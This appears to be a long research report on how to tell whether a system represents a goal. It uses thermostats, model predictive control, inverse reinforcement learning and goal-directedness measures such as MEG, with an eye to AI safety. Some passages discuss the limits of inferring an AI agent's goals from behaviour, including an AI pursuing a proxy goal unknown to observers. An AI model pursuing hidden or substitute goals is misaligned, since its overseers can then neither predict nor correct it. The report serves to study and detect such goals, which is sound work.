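Controller A seems to meet this criterion, though this is not obvious, and a sceptic could say that r is just one voltage offsetting another. The cell that holds r contains the same pattern that the sensor would deliver if the room were at 20 degrees, and the subtraction comes to zero at the right moment only because of that match. Explaining why storing 22 makes the room warmer requires mentioning what the number stands for, so r does seem to have a representational role, though a very small one.

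Ramsey might not agree. He accepts internal maps and models as representations but is sceptical about states that merely respond to some condition. A target fits neither group well, because its function is not to match the room as it is.

### Telling a target from a reading

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, the mistake is in his list, which he can correct, whereas if the shopper's list differs, the mistake is in what the shopper bought.

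Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains meaning by biological function, distinguishes descriptive content, like that of the detective's list, from directive content, like that of the shopper's list. A directive state functions to get the parts of the system that use it to bring about the condition it stands for. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea applies a similar distinction to the internal states that cognitive scientists study. A goal representation therefore needs directive content. A world model can have only descriptive content, which is one reason finding a good model inside a system does not show that the system has a goal.

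In a room at 18 degrees, Controller A has one cell containing 18 and another containing 20. Both cells store temperatures in the same code, so an engineer who looked only at the cells could not tell the reading from the target. The 20 is the target because of how the rest of the system responds when the two numbers differ. It heats the room until the reading approaches 20 and leaves the 20 unchanged.

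Suppose someone reverses the inputs to the subtraction, so that the controller computes 2(y − 20). A room at 21 degrees gets heat, a room at 19 gets cooling, and in a well-insulated house the temperature moves further and further from 20. The cell still contains 20, but philosophers would disagree about whether it still contains a target. Millikan derives a state's function from the history that explains why it is there, so on her account the device is a faulty thermostat with a target of 20. If only present use counts, 20 is now a temperature that the device moves the room away from. The same disagreement could arise over a trained network, whose history is its training.

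Some states are descriptive and directive at once. Millikan's examples include the call a hen uses to announce food and summon her chicks. Controller A's error signal is similar, because a value of 2 indicates that the room is two degrees too cold and also makes the heater run. Controller B's signal to its heater also has directive content of a kind, but that content is to produce 4 units of heat, which is not yet a goal of 20 degrees.

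Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns ideas like these into three conditions for representation in neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property of the network's input if it carries information about that property, if the network uses that information in its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test each condition. For example, if a network has to choose between "is" and "are", they can train a probe, a small classifier, to read from the activations whether the subject is plural. They can erase that information and see whether the network gets worse at the task. They can also write in the wrong value and see whether the network chooses the wrong verb.

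All three conditions would have to change for a goal. First, the information has to concern an outcome that may not exist yet. A competent system usually reaches its target, so a probe that seems to detect the target may instead be detecting a forecast of the outcome. A leaky room would separate the two, because the target could be 20 while an accurate forecast is 18. Second, the system has to use the information to select actions for their effect on the outcome, so that writing in a new value makes it work towards a different one. Third, the possibility of going unfulfilled has to replace the possibility of misrepresenting, because a target of 20 in a room at 18 is unfulfilled, not false. A target can still be wrong in another way, as when a user asks for 20 and the thermostat stores 26.

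### Definitions made for goals

In 1989 the Oxford animal behaviour researcher David McFarland divided systems into three kinds. A goal-achieving system can recognise its goal on arrival, or at least change its behaviour there, but its surroundings largely determine whether it arrives, as with an animal that wanders at random and stops when it finds food. A goal-seeking system tends towards an end state without explicitly representing it, like a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*, a debate between three scientists and three philosophers published the same year, McFarland questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour at all.

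In *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi used only two categories. In a goal-oriented system, design, evolution or learning has shaped the behaviour so that it leads to some result. In a goal-governed system, an internal representation of the result regulates the behaviour. Controller A is goal-directed for McFarland and goal-governed for Conte and Castelfranchi, at least if r counts as a representation. Both classifications depend on an observer already knowing how to recognise a representation, so they don't settle the hard cases.

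In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask for more than a stored target. They propose that goals control rational behaviour, meaning they steer an agent towards actions likely to achieve them, and that goals are compositional, meaning they combine systematically with each other and with new knowledge. They offer these properties as what most formal accounts of goals try to capture, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Their example is a runner who wants to complete the Boston marathon and avoid injury. To meet both goals, the runner lengthens practice runs only gradually. If the runner then learns that stretching prevents injuries, they add it to their routine, although it was not part of either goal. Psychologists rely on this combination of goals with new knowledge when they make a reward worthless and watch whether a rat stops working for it.

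An example from Cummins shows what a system without this property would lack. Most people whose appliance won't start have the goal of getting it going and the belief that unplugged appliances don't start. From these they infer that they should check the plug. An experienced repairer may simply follow the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug", which is faster but contains neither the goal nor the belief. If both learn that this model runs on a battery, the person who reasoned from the goal and belief has a reason to skip the plug, while someone with only the rule would go on checking it. A compiled policy would likewise keep producing an action after the reason for it no longer applied.

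An agent can do better by combining its goals before it plans than by combining the behaviours it learned for each goal. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one on one side, and the best route by way of a small pink one on the other. Averaging the two routes may send the rat up the middle, where it misses both small cheeses. If it combines the goals first and then plans, it collects all three cheeses.

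The form of a goal representation also limits which goals it can hold. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by scoring what it does, designers usually express a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each experience. The agent tries to make the total large. Abel and Ho report an earlier proof that some goals cannot be expressed this way if each reward depends only on the current state. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and is supposed to turn the same way both times. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and b₁ and b₂ those in the second. The acceptable routes earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂, and the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so both acceptable routes cannot earn more than both unacceptable ones. A system that remembered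 its first turn could pursue this goal easily, but a researcher could not find the goal in it as separate scores for each turn, because no such scores can express it.

Even when two forms express the same goal, one may be easier to use. Abel and Ho note that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for much the same behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from the second, because thinking of a dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Kirsh's point about the fifth root is similar.

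### Five marks, applied to four systems

These proposals yield five marks of an explicit goal representation that an engineer or experimenter could test by intervening in a system. A separate part carries the target, and the system uses that part to select its actions. An experimenter can rewrite the target without changing the means of reaching it. The target also combines with new information, and it can remain in place while unfulfilled. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes tests by intervention to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise goal information.

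The table shows how the marks apply to a ball in a bowl, the two thermostats, and a route planner that searches a stored road map for the shortest route to a stored destination.

| Mark | Ball in a bowl | Controller B | Controller A | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate carrier | No: the whole bowl fixes the resting place | Partly: 40 means 20 degrees only alongside the 2 | Yes: the cell containing 20 | Yes: the stored destination |
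| Used to select actions | No: gravity and the slope move the ball | Partly: B uses the 40, but nothing uses a 20 | Yes: the controller subtracts the reading from it | Yes: the planner keeps only routes that end there |
| Rewritable without changing the means | Yes: move the bowl | Partly: changing the 40 works, but changing the 2 also moves the target | Yes: store 22 | Yes: enter a new address |
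| Combines with new information | No | No | No | Yes: mark a road as closed and it finds another route |
| Can go unfulfilled | No: wherever the ball stops, the forces on it balance | Only if the 40 counts as a target | Yes: it still contains 20 while the room stays at 18 | Yes: it keeps an island address that no road reaches |

The ball's one success, on rewritability, comes from moving the entire system. When a person moves the bowl ten centimetres to the left, the resting place moves by the same amount and the slope stays the same, so the ball rolls to its new "target" just as it rolled to the old one. Rewritability is good evidence for a goal representation only when the edit is confined to a part that carries the target.

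Controller B's target is partly explicit, because changing its 40 moves the target without changing the strength of its response. One could even treat the multiplication by 2 as part of the sensor, since the circuit does not determine where the sensor ends. B would then have a sensor that counts in half-degrees and a stored target of 40 half-degrees, comparable to the distance stored in a bimetal thermostat. B's target is still less explicit than A's, because B's 2 sets both the strength of the response and the scale of the reading, whereas A's k sets only the strength.

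Most people would probably be surprised that a thermostat scores four out of five. The mark that A fails is partly a test of whether a system has a world model. The planner can use new information about roads because it has a map to add it to, but A has no world model for its target to combine with. A system may therefore fail this mark because it lacks a model, or because its goal is in a form its model cannot use. A fails for the first reason, since an engineer could add a program that modelled open windows and electricity prices and let it read and adjust the 20. With B, the added program would also need information about the 2.

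Search is not among the marks, although the planner does it. A printed book could list, for every junction in a city and every destination, which way to turn next. A driver who looks up a destination and follows the book has an explicit goal, and can change it by turning to another page. The publisher compared the routes in advance, so the driver and the book don't search and together would not count as a mesa-optimizer. They would have the same four marks as Controller A. If a bridge closed after the book was printed, the driver would still follow the old directions to it.

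## Can two systems behave identically when only one represents a goal?

Engineers sometimes turn a controller that plans into something like the printed book of directions, and they can prove that its behaviour stays the same. Process industries such as oil refining have used the planning version, called model predictive control, for more than forty years. At every step, the controller takes the latest readings, uses a model of the plant to predict the results of possible sequences of actions, and finds the sequence with the lowest total cost. The designers write the formula for this cost, usually with one penalty for missing the target and another for effort. The controller carries out only the first action, then starts again with new readings.

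Suppose a tank is x degrees too warm, and the controller can raise its temperature by u degrees over the next minute, with negative values meaning cooling. The equipment can change the temperature by at most one degree a minute. The controller chooses u to minimise (x + u)² + u², where x + u is the error one minute ahead. If the tank is one degree too warm, this sum is 1 with no cooling, 1 with a full degree of cooling, and 0.5, its minimum, with half a degree of cooling.

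A designer can solve this problem for every x in advance. Without the limit on the equipment, the best action is always u = −x/2. With it, the answer is a table of three rules:

- If x is between −2 and 2, set u to −x/2.
- If x is above 2, set u to −1.
- If x is below −2, set u to 1.

A device that stores only this table gives the same output as the planning controller for every x. But compiling the controller has removed the goal (the cost), the world model (the prediction that the error will be x + u) and the search (the comparison of alternatives).

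Alberto Bemporad and colleagues showed how to do this for larger problems in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002). When the plant is linear and the penalties are squares, the answer always has the same form as the tank's, with the possible states divided into regions and one linear rule for each region. The number of regions tends to grow exponentially with the number of limits, so the method suits small problems with one or two inputs to adjust.

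Engineers call the table "explicit" model predictive control because it gives the control rule directly, and *Learning explicit predictive controllers* (2021) calls the version that optimises at every step "implicit". This report reverses that usage and describes the version that optimises as having the explicit goal.

A table can still keep part of the goal. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) treats the setpoint as another input, so the precomputed rules depend on both the plant's state and the target. For the tank, with y as its temperature and r as the target, the middle rule becomes u = (r − y)/2, which is Controller A with k = 1/2. An operator can enter a new target at any time, but no part of the device stores the trade-off between accuracy and effort. If energy becomes expensive, someone has to revise the cost function and compute a new table.

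### One behaviour, two pairs of belief and goal

The trade-off is easier to study in a problem without limits on the equipment, which engineers call the linear-quadratic regulator. Let x be the number of degrees by which a chemical reactor is too warm, and let it change at the rate

x' = ax + u.

The number a describes how an error changes without control. The error stays the same if a is zero, grows if a is positive, as when a warmer mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, and shrinks if a is negative, as when an overheated room leaks heat. The cost function is the integral of qx² + u² over all future time, so q sets how much an error matters compared with effort.

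To find the best rule, suppose that the lowest possible cost from an error of x is px². Under the best rule, the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the controller incurs it, so the smallest possible value of

qx² + u² + 2px(ax + u)

is zero. The u that gives this smallest value is −px. The best rule is therefore u = −kx with k = p, and substituting it back gives

k² − 2ak − q = 0, or k = a + √(a² + q).

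With a = 0 and q = 4, k is 2. With a = 0.5 and q = 2, k is also 2. A controller that models errors as constant when left uncorrected therefore behaves exactly like one that models them as growing and gives them half the weight. "Belief" here means the value of a that a controller uses in its calculation. That value may be wrong, so the observer cannot find it by measuring the reactor. A third controller that stores only the rule u = −2x behaves the same way too.

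The three controllers can behave differently when the reactor changes. Suppose its true a starts at 0, rises to 0.5 after a change of catalyst, and then falls to −1 after someone removes the insulation. Each time, the controllers that store a value of a receive the new one and recompute k. The table shows the k that each controller uses.

| Controller | At first | After a becomes 0.5 | After a becomes −1 |
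|---|---|---|---|
| Stores q = 4, and a = 0 at first | 2 | 2.56 | 1.24 |
| Stores q = 2, and a = 0.5 at first | 2 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Stores only u = −2x | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first change distinguishes the controller with q = 4 from the other two, but it doesn't separate those two from each other, because the controller with q = 2 already used a = 0.5 and has no reason to adjust. Failure to adjust is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal, since the system may already have accounted for the new conditions. The effect of adjusting can also be too small to notice easily. With a = 0.5 and q = 4, keeping k at 2 gives a cost only about 4 percent higher than changing it to 2.56.

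A controller needs more than a goal to adjust. If the first controller received no information about the catalyst, it would also stay at 2, even though it would still contain its goal of 4. The experiment tests for a goal together with a world model that the system can update. It does not test for search, because these controllers solve one equation without comparing alternatives.

The competing descriptions can even disagree about the target. Controllers A and B both hold the leaky room at 18 degrees, and their common rule, u = 40 − 2y, is the same function as

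u = 4 + 2(18 − y).

When the street is at 10 degrees, a room at 18 degrees loses 4 units of heat to it. An observer could therefore describe controllers A and B as aiming at 20 and ignoring the loss, or as aiming at 18 and supplying the 4 units in advance. If the street cooled to 0 degrees, a controller that worked in the second way and had the street temperature as an input would increase the advance supply to 9 units and hold the room at 18, whereas A and B would let it fall to 16.

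### Working back from behaviour to goals

Bellman and Kalaba asked how to recover the criterion behind an optimal policy in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963). Rudolf Kalman took up the linear case in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). In *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025), Cao, Li and colleagues credit Kalman with introducing the field.

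For the reactor, an observer who sees k and knows which a the controller uses can solve the inverse problem by calculating q = k² − 2ak. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves a similar result for plants with several variables, given a known plant and a long enough record of the controller's behaviour. Even then, the cost can be recovered only up to scale. As Cao and colleagues point out, multiplying the whole cost by a positive number leaves the controller unchanged, so 4x² + u² and 40x² + 10u² both give k = 2. This rescaling only changes the units in which the cost is measured. The serious ambiguity in the reactor comes from not knowing the controller's a.

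Some rules fit no cost of this form. With a = 0.5, a controller with k = 0.8 brings the error back to zero, but the formula gives q = −0.16, which would make errors desirable. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) uses this fact when it learns a controller from examples, by allowing only rules that are optimal for some quadratic cost. So an observer can test the claim that a controller minimises such a cost, and may find it false.

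The exception disappears if the observer allows a wider range of cost functions. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) showed that every linear rule without memory is optimal for some quadratic cost, if the cost can include a product of the state and the control. For the rule with k = 0.8, one such cost is (u + 0.8x)², which is zero exactly when the controller follows the rule. This "goal" is to do what the controller already does, so it explains nothing. Any numerical measure of goal-directedness has to discount goals like this one, or every rule would score perfectly.

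AI researchers study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the task is to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state, the agent's action leads to at least as much total future reward as any alternative, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or cross to the other, and it always goes to the second room and stays there. The condition then requires only that the second room's reward be at least as large as the first's. Rewards of 0 for the first room and 1 for the second satisfy it, as do −100 and 3. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because every action then leads to the same total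 reward.

All of this assumes that the agent chooses well, but people often don't. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore treated behaviour as the product of a reward and a possibly faulty planning method. They proved that behaviour doesn't determine which reward and planning method produced it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, and neither does watching the agent in more environments.

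The reactor shows why more environments may not help. A planner that maximizes the reward −(4x² + u²) behaves the same, for every value of a, as one that minimizes the reward 4x² + u². Changing the sign hardly makes the second description more complicated.

This ambiguity seems less serious than it sounds if the question is what is inside a controller. Both descriptions refer to the same stored 4, which the machine uses to keep errors small, so the second description has the goal backwards. The ambiguity is much more troubling with people. Someone on a diet who eats cake every evening may want the cake more than the weight loss, or may keep making a mistake by their own standards, and watching them for more evenings won't settle which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative" assumptions, which do not come from the observations.

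### Letting the observer choose the environment

If the agent does choose well, an observer who can change its surroundings can learn a lot about its rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that takes the shortest path to a square x from anywhere in a maze. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, also gives a smaller reward. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent heads for y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

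Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can arrange any environment can recover an agent's whole reward function, except for its units and zero point, to any desired precision. The observer first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, then pairs the winners again until only the most rewarding state is left. A similar process finds the least rewarding one. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. One environment can hold a comparison for every state, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 states, about ten experiments find the best state, ten find the worst, and ten more locate every other reward to within a thousandth of the range.

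Their simulations show that using a single environment can be much worse. In ten-by-ten mazes where the largest reward was 10, even the best of 1,300 procedures that used only one maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also relies on several tasks. It notes that the ambiguity remains if a person and a machine work on only one task, even when the person actively teaches the machine.

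This is a strong result about which goal an agent has, but it assumes that the agent has one. Amin and Singh's agent behaves optimally in every environment that the observer builds, so it has to work out new behaviour from the same reward each time. A compiled controller doesn't do this. An observer who calculated q in each version of the reactor would get 4, then 2, then 8 for the rule u = −2x, but 4 every time for a controller that stored q = 4 and knew the current a. Inferring the same goal in every environment is therefore better evidence that a controller represents a goal than finding some goal that fits each one.

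Real agents, however, rarely behave optimally. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider Amin and Singh's assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They had such an agent walk to a goal square in small mazes. One maze contained a key but no door for it to open, and the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of its runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The moves alone do not show whether the agent valued keys or was distracted by this one, but an observer who assumed optimal behaviour would have to conclude that it valued them.

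Prediction can fail even when the observer knows the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise the number of patients who recover. It correctly predicts that 40 percent of its present patients will recover on the first treatment and 60 percent on the second. If it then has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level, its choice will depend on its internal model. One possible model predicts that 20 percent of these new patients will recover on the first treatment and 80 percent on the second, so an AI with that model will choose the second. Another model makes the same predictions about the present patients but predicts 80 percent and 40 percent for the new ones, so an AI with that model will choose the first. The AI's past behaviour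 fits both models.

Bellot and colleagues calculated how much an observer can still infer. Forty percent of the current patients already have that blood pressure, and of these, all recover on the second treatment and half on the first. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would do if their blood pressure were fixed at that level. The AI could therefore expect anything from 40 to 100 percent of patients to recover on the second treatment, and anything from 20 to 80 percent on the first. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90 percent of patients already had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the ranges would be 90 to 100 percent for the second treatment and 45 to 55 percent for the first, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose the second.

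Watching the AI in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the AI learns that something about the patients has changed and not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice, however much past behaviour they have seen. The same is true if the AI pursues a substitute for recovery and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. In these theorems, goals and world models are descriptions that fit an agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the agent's architecture, so even a perfect prediction would not show that the AI contains the model or the goal.

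### A table that passes every test

Changing the plant exposed the rule u = −2x because the rule had only one value of k. Its builder could have prepared for this with a 201-row table listing the best k for every a from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, all calculated with q = 4. Given the current value of a, the table would choose a k within 0.01 of the planner's anywhere in that range. It would pass all the tests of the reactor described so far, and the inferred q would be very close to 4 each time. Something has to calculate the entries, but that work is finished before the tests begin.

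An observer could still expose the table by choosing a = 4. The planner would use a k of about 8.5, whereas the last row of the table contains 3.2, which is too weak to stop the error from growing. But a builder who expected this test could have added a row for it. Any finite list of tests has a finite list of correct answers, and a large enough table can contain them all. Response times might reveal the table, since looking up an answer is often faster than calculating one, but the builder could add a delay.

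In practice, tables can become too large to store. With ten sensors that can each show a hundred values, a table with a row for every combination needs 10²⁰ rows. A small device that copes with conditions its builder could not have foreseen is very unlikely to be using such a table. It might use a compact formula instead, but the obvious formula for the reactor, k = a + √(a² + 4), contains 4, the value of q. A device that calculates k this way stores q, whatever its builder calls the number.

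Editing the controllers' internals is a more direct test. If a technician changes the planner's stored q from 4 to 16, k becomes 4 when a is 0, about 4.5 when a is 0.5, and about 3.1 when a is −1. This single edit produces the right behaviour for the new goal in every version of the reactor. To get the same result from the table, the technician would have to rewrite all 201 rows. A bigger table could have a separate page for each q and a dial to select the page. The dial would then explicitly represent the goal, like the destination that the driver looked up in the printed book.

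## Is having a goal a fact about the system or about the best description of it?

Editing a controller's parts is a good way to find a stored goal, but goals may not have to be stored anywhere. On one influential view, a system has a goal if describing it that way is a good way to predict what it does. Controllers A and B must then either both have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees or both lack it, whatever their memory cells contain.

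### The beliefs of a thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that we may say a machine believes or wants something when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying so is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Even if we have a program's complete code, simulating it may be a billion times too slow, but anyone can work out roughly what a program with certain beliefs and goals will do. In another essay, McCarthy wrote that we have reason enough to ascribe a mental quality if it accounts for behaviour sufficiently well.

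The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. According to Searle's account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right.

Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view. He distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting a system. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a bimetal thermostat calculates how far the strip will bend. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the device will do what its makers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thermostat as a rational agent that wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, and so predicts that it will turn on the heater. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well really has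 beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all it takes to have them.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. He held that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature only because tools are extensions of human purposes. In his view, whether something has a mind cannot be "in the eye of the beholder", since anyone could then decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't. He also argued that a theory attributing beliefs to thermostats cannot explain how minds differ from thermostats, which a theory of mind should do.

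McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he ascribed beliefs to a system only where they are the best way to express what someone knows about it, not to every telephone and light switch. For example, one can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

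In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett responds to the charge that goals are only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would foresee exactly which finger movements place an order for shares, but would miss that many other movements and sounds would have placed the same order. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Dennett later argued that although tools borrow their purposes from people, people's purposes are themselves borrowed from natural selection.

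This answer seems to work for hurricanes, because treating a hurricane as wanting something doesn't help anyone predict its path. But it doesn't distinguish controllers A and B, because they produce exactly the same pattern. Dennett could accept that A contains a representation of 20 degrees and B does not, since he thought an internal state counts as a representation because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system that already fits the intentional stance. He would add that both controllers want the room at 20. In Dennett's sense, then, a system can have a goal without representing it.

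Ascribing beliefs to a program can help people repair it as well as predict it. McCarthy pointed out that people often fix a program by first diagnosing a false belief and then reading only enough of the code to find how the program represents it. The same method works for goals in Controller A. If the room is at 26 degrees, the technician can guess that the controller "wants" 26 and look for a cell containing that number. The same guess about B predicts the room's temperature just as well but is much less useful for working out where to look.

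### Device or agent

"A good method of predicting" is vague, and several groups of AI researchers have tried to make it exact. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two families of hypotheses about a system using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis from how well it predicted the evidence. A device hypothesis is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis consists of a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action by that standard but sometimes makes a mistake.

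Each family assigns a probability to the actions that the observer saw, averaged over all the hypotheses in it. If the device family gives them probability D and the agent family gives them probability G, and the observer starts with even odds, then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

In the most general version, simpler hypotheses get more weight. A description n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

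A thermostat is on the boundary between device and agent. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short and predict its behavior about equally well. A falling stone is clearly a device, because the hypothesis that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme. It can play Go well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system can look very much like an agent without doing any search.

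Orseau and colleagues tested their method on an object moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the object went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, the odds were nearly 100,000 to one that it was an agent. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route there was unlikely to be an accident.

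In another run, the object headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. The calculation overwhelmingly favoured an agent when the agent hypotheses allowed a change of goal, and a device when they required a single goal throughout. The object's movements were the same in both calculations, so the result depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

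Controllers A and B must get the same score, because the formula uses only inputs and outputs, and both u = 2(20 − y) and u = 40 − 2y can serve as device hypotheses whichever controller is installed.

### What if the heater cooled the room?

A stone that is exactly the right size can block a pipe very well, but only by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, worry that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake the stone for an agent. They also note that a single either-or choice is already so short to describe that citing a goal can't shorten the description much. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. The stone doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

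In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on what its actions lead to. A mouse that always goes right out of habit would have behaved the same way until the change.

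Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. At 18 degrees, Controller A still calls for 4 units of heat and gets 4 units of cooling. The room gets colder, so A calls for still more. B does the same, and neither is an agent by this definition. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built A with k = −2, or B with u = 2y − 40. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy usually stays fixed, so the agent is the training process.

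Controller A stores a goal but fails the test because it has no way to learn what its heater does. The test detects a goal only in a system that also has a world model, or some other way to respond when its actions have new consequences.

Controllers A and B can't get different results as finished devices, because they react identically to a reversed heater and to everything else. Their results can differ if we also count how they were created, but then the difference lies in their histories. Suppose an engineer who knew about the heater wired one copy of B, and a training procedure produced another by imitating a recording of A's outputs. If the heater had been a cooler, the engineer would have reversed both constants, but the training procedure would still have imitated the same recording, so two internally identical copies of B would get different results.

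*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises another problem. The method requires someone to separate ordinary variables from "mechanisms", which describe how the variables affect one another, and there is no rule for doing so. For example, the reactor's 201-row table passes if the number a is part of the reactor's mechanism, because the table then adapts its policy whenever a changes. It fails if a is just another sensor reading, because the table then has a single rule that never adapts.

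### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain utility function than by assuming it acts at random.

An agent may pursue a goal without being very good at it, so the assumption has to cover every level of skill. For each average utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most of it avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

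MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π*(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the policy the system follows, and π* is the predicting policy, over which the maximum is taken. The sum covers all the system's decisions. For each decision, s is what the system observes, d is what it does, and n is the number of available actions. E is the average when the system follows π.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With a single decision like this, the predicting policies all make the probability of going towards the cheese proportional to e^β and that of going away proportional to e^−β, where β measures the mouse's skill. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives proportions of 2 to ½, or 80 percent to 20 percent.

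The move's log probability under this policy is ln 0.8 = −0.22 when the mouse goes towards the cheese, and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when it goes away. The average is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50. For random guessing, it is always ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum score for one choice between two actions.

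A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues think this is reasonable, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they suggest that anyone who disagrees could put a minus sign in front of the score.

Every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the trivial goal of doing what it already does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define utility over outcomes, such as room temperature, rather than actions. But the observer then has to choose the right outcomes, and a system pursuing something that nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score.

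The goal with the highest score may also not be the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for an agent on a windy four-by-ten grid with a cliff, where one to four adjoining squares counted as the goal. With one goal square, the policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. With three goal squares it scored 16.8, because many more policies do well when the goal is easy. When the algorithm could choose the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

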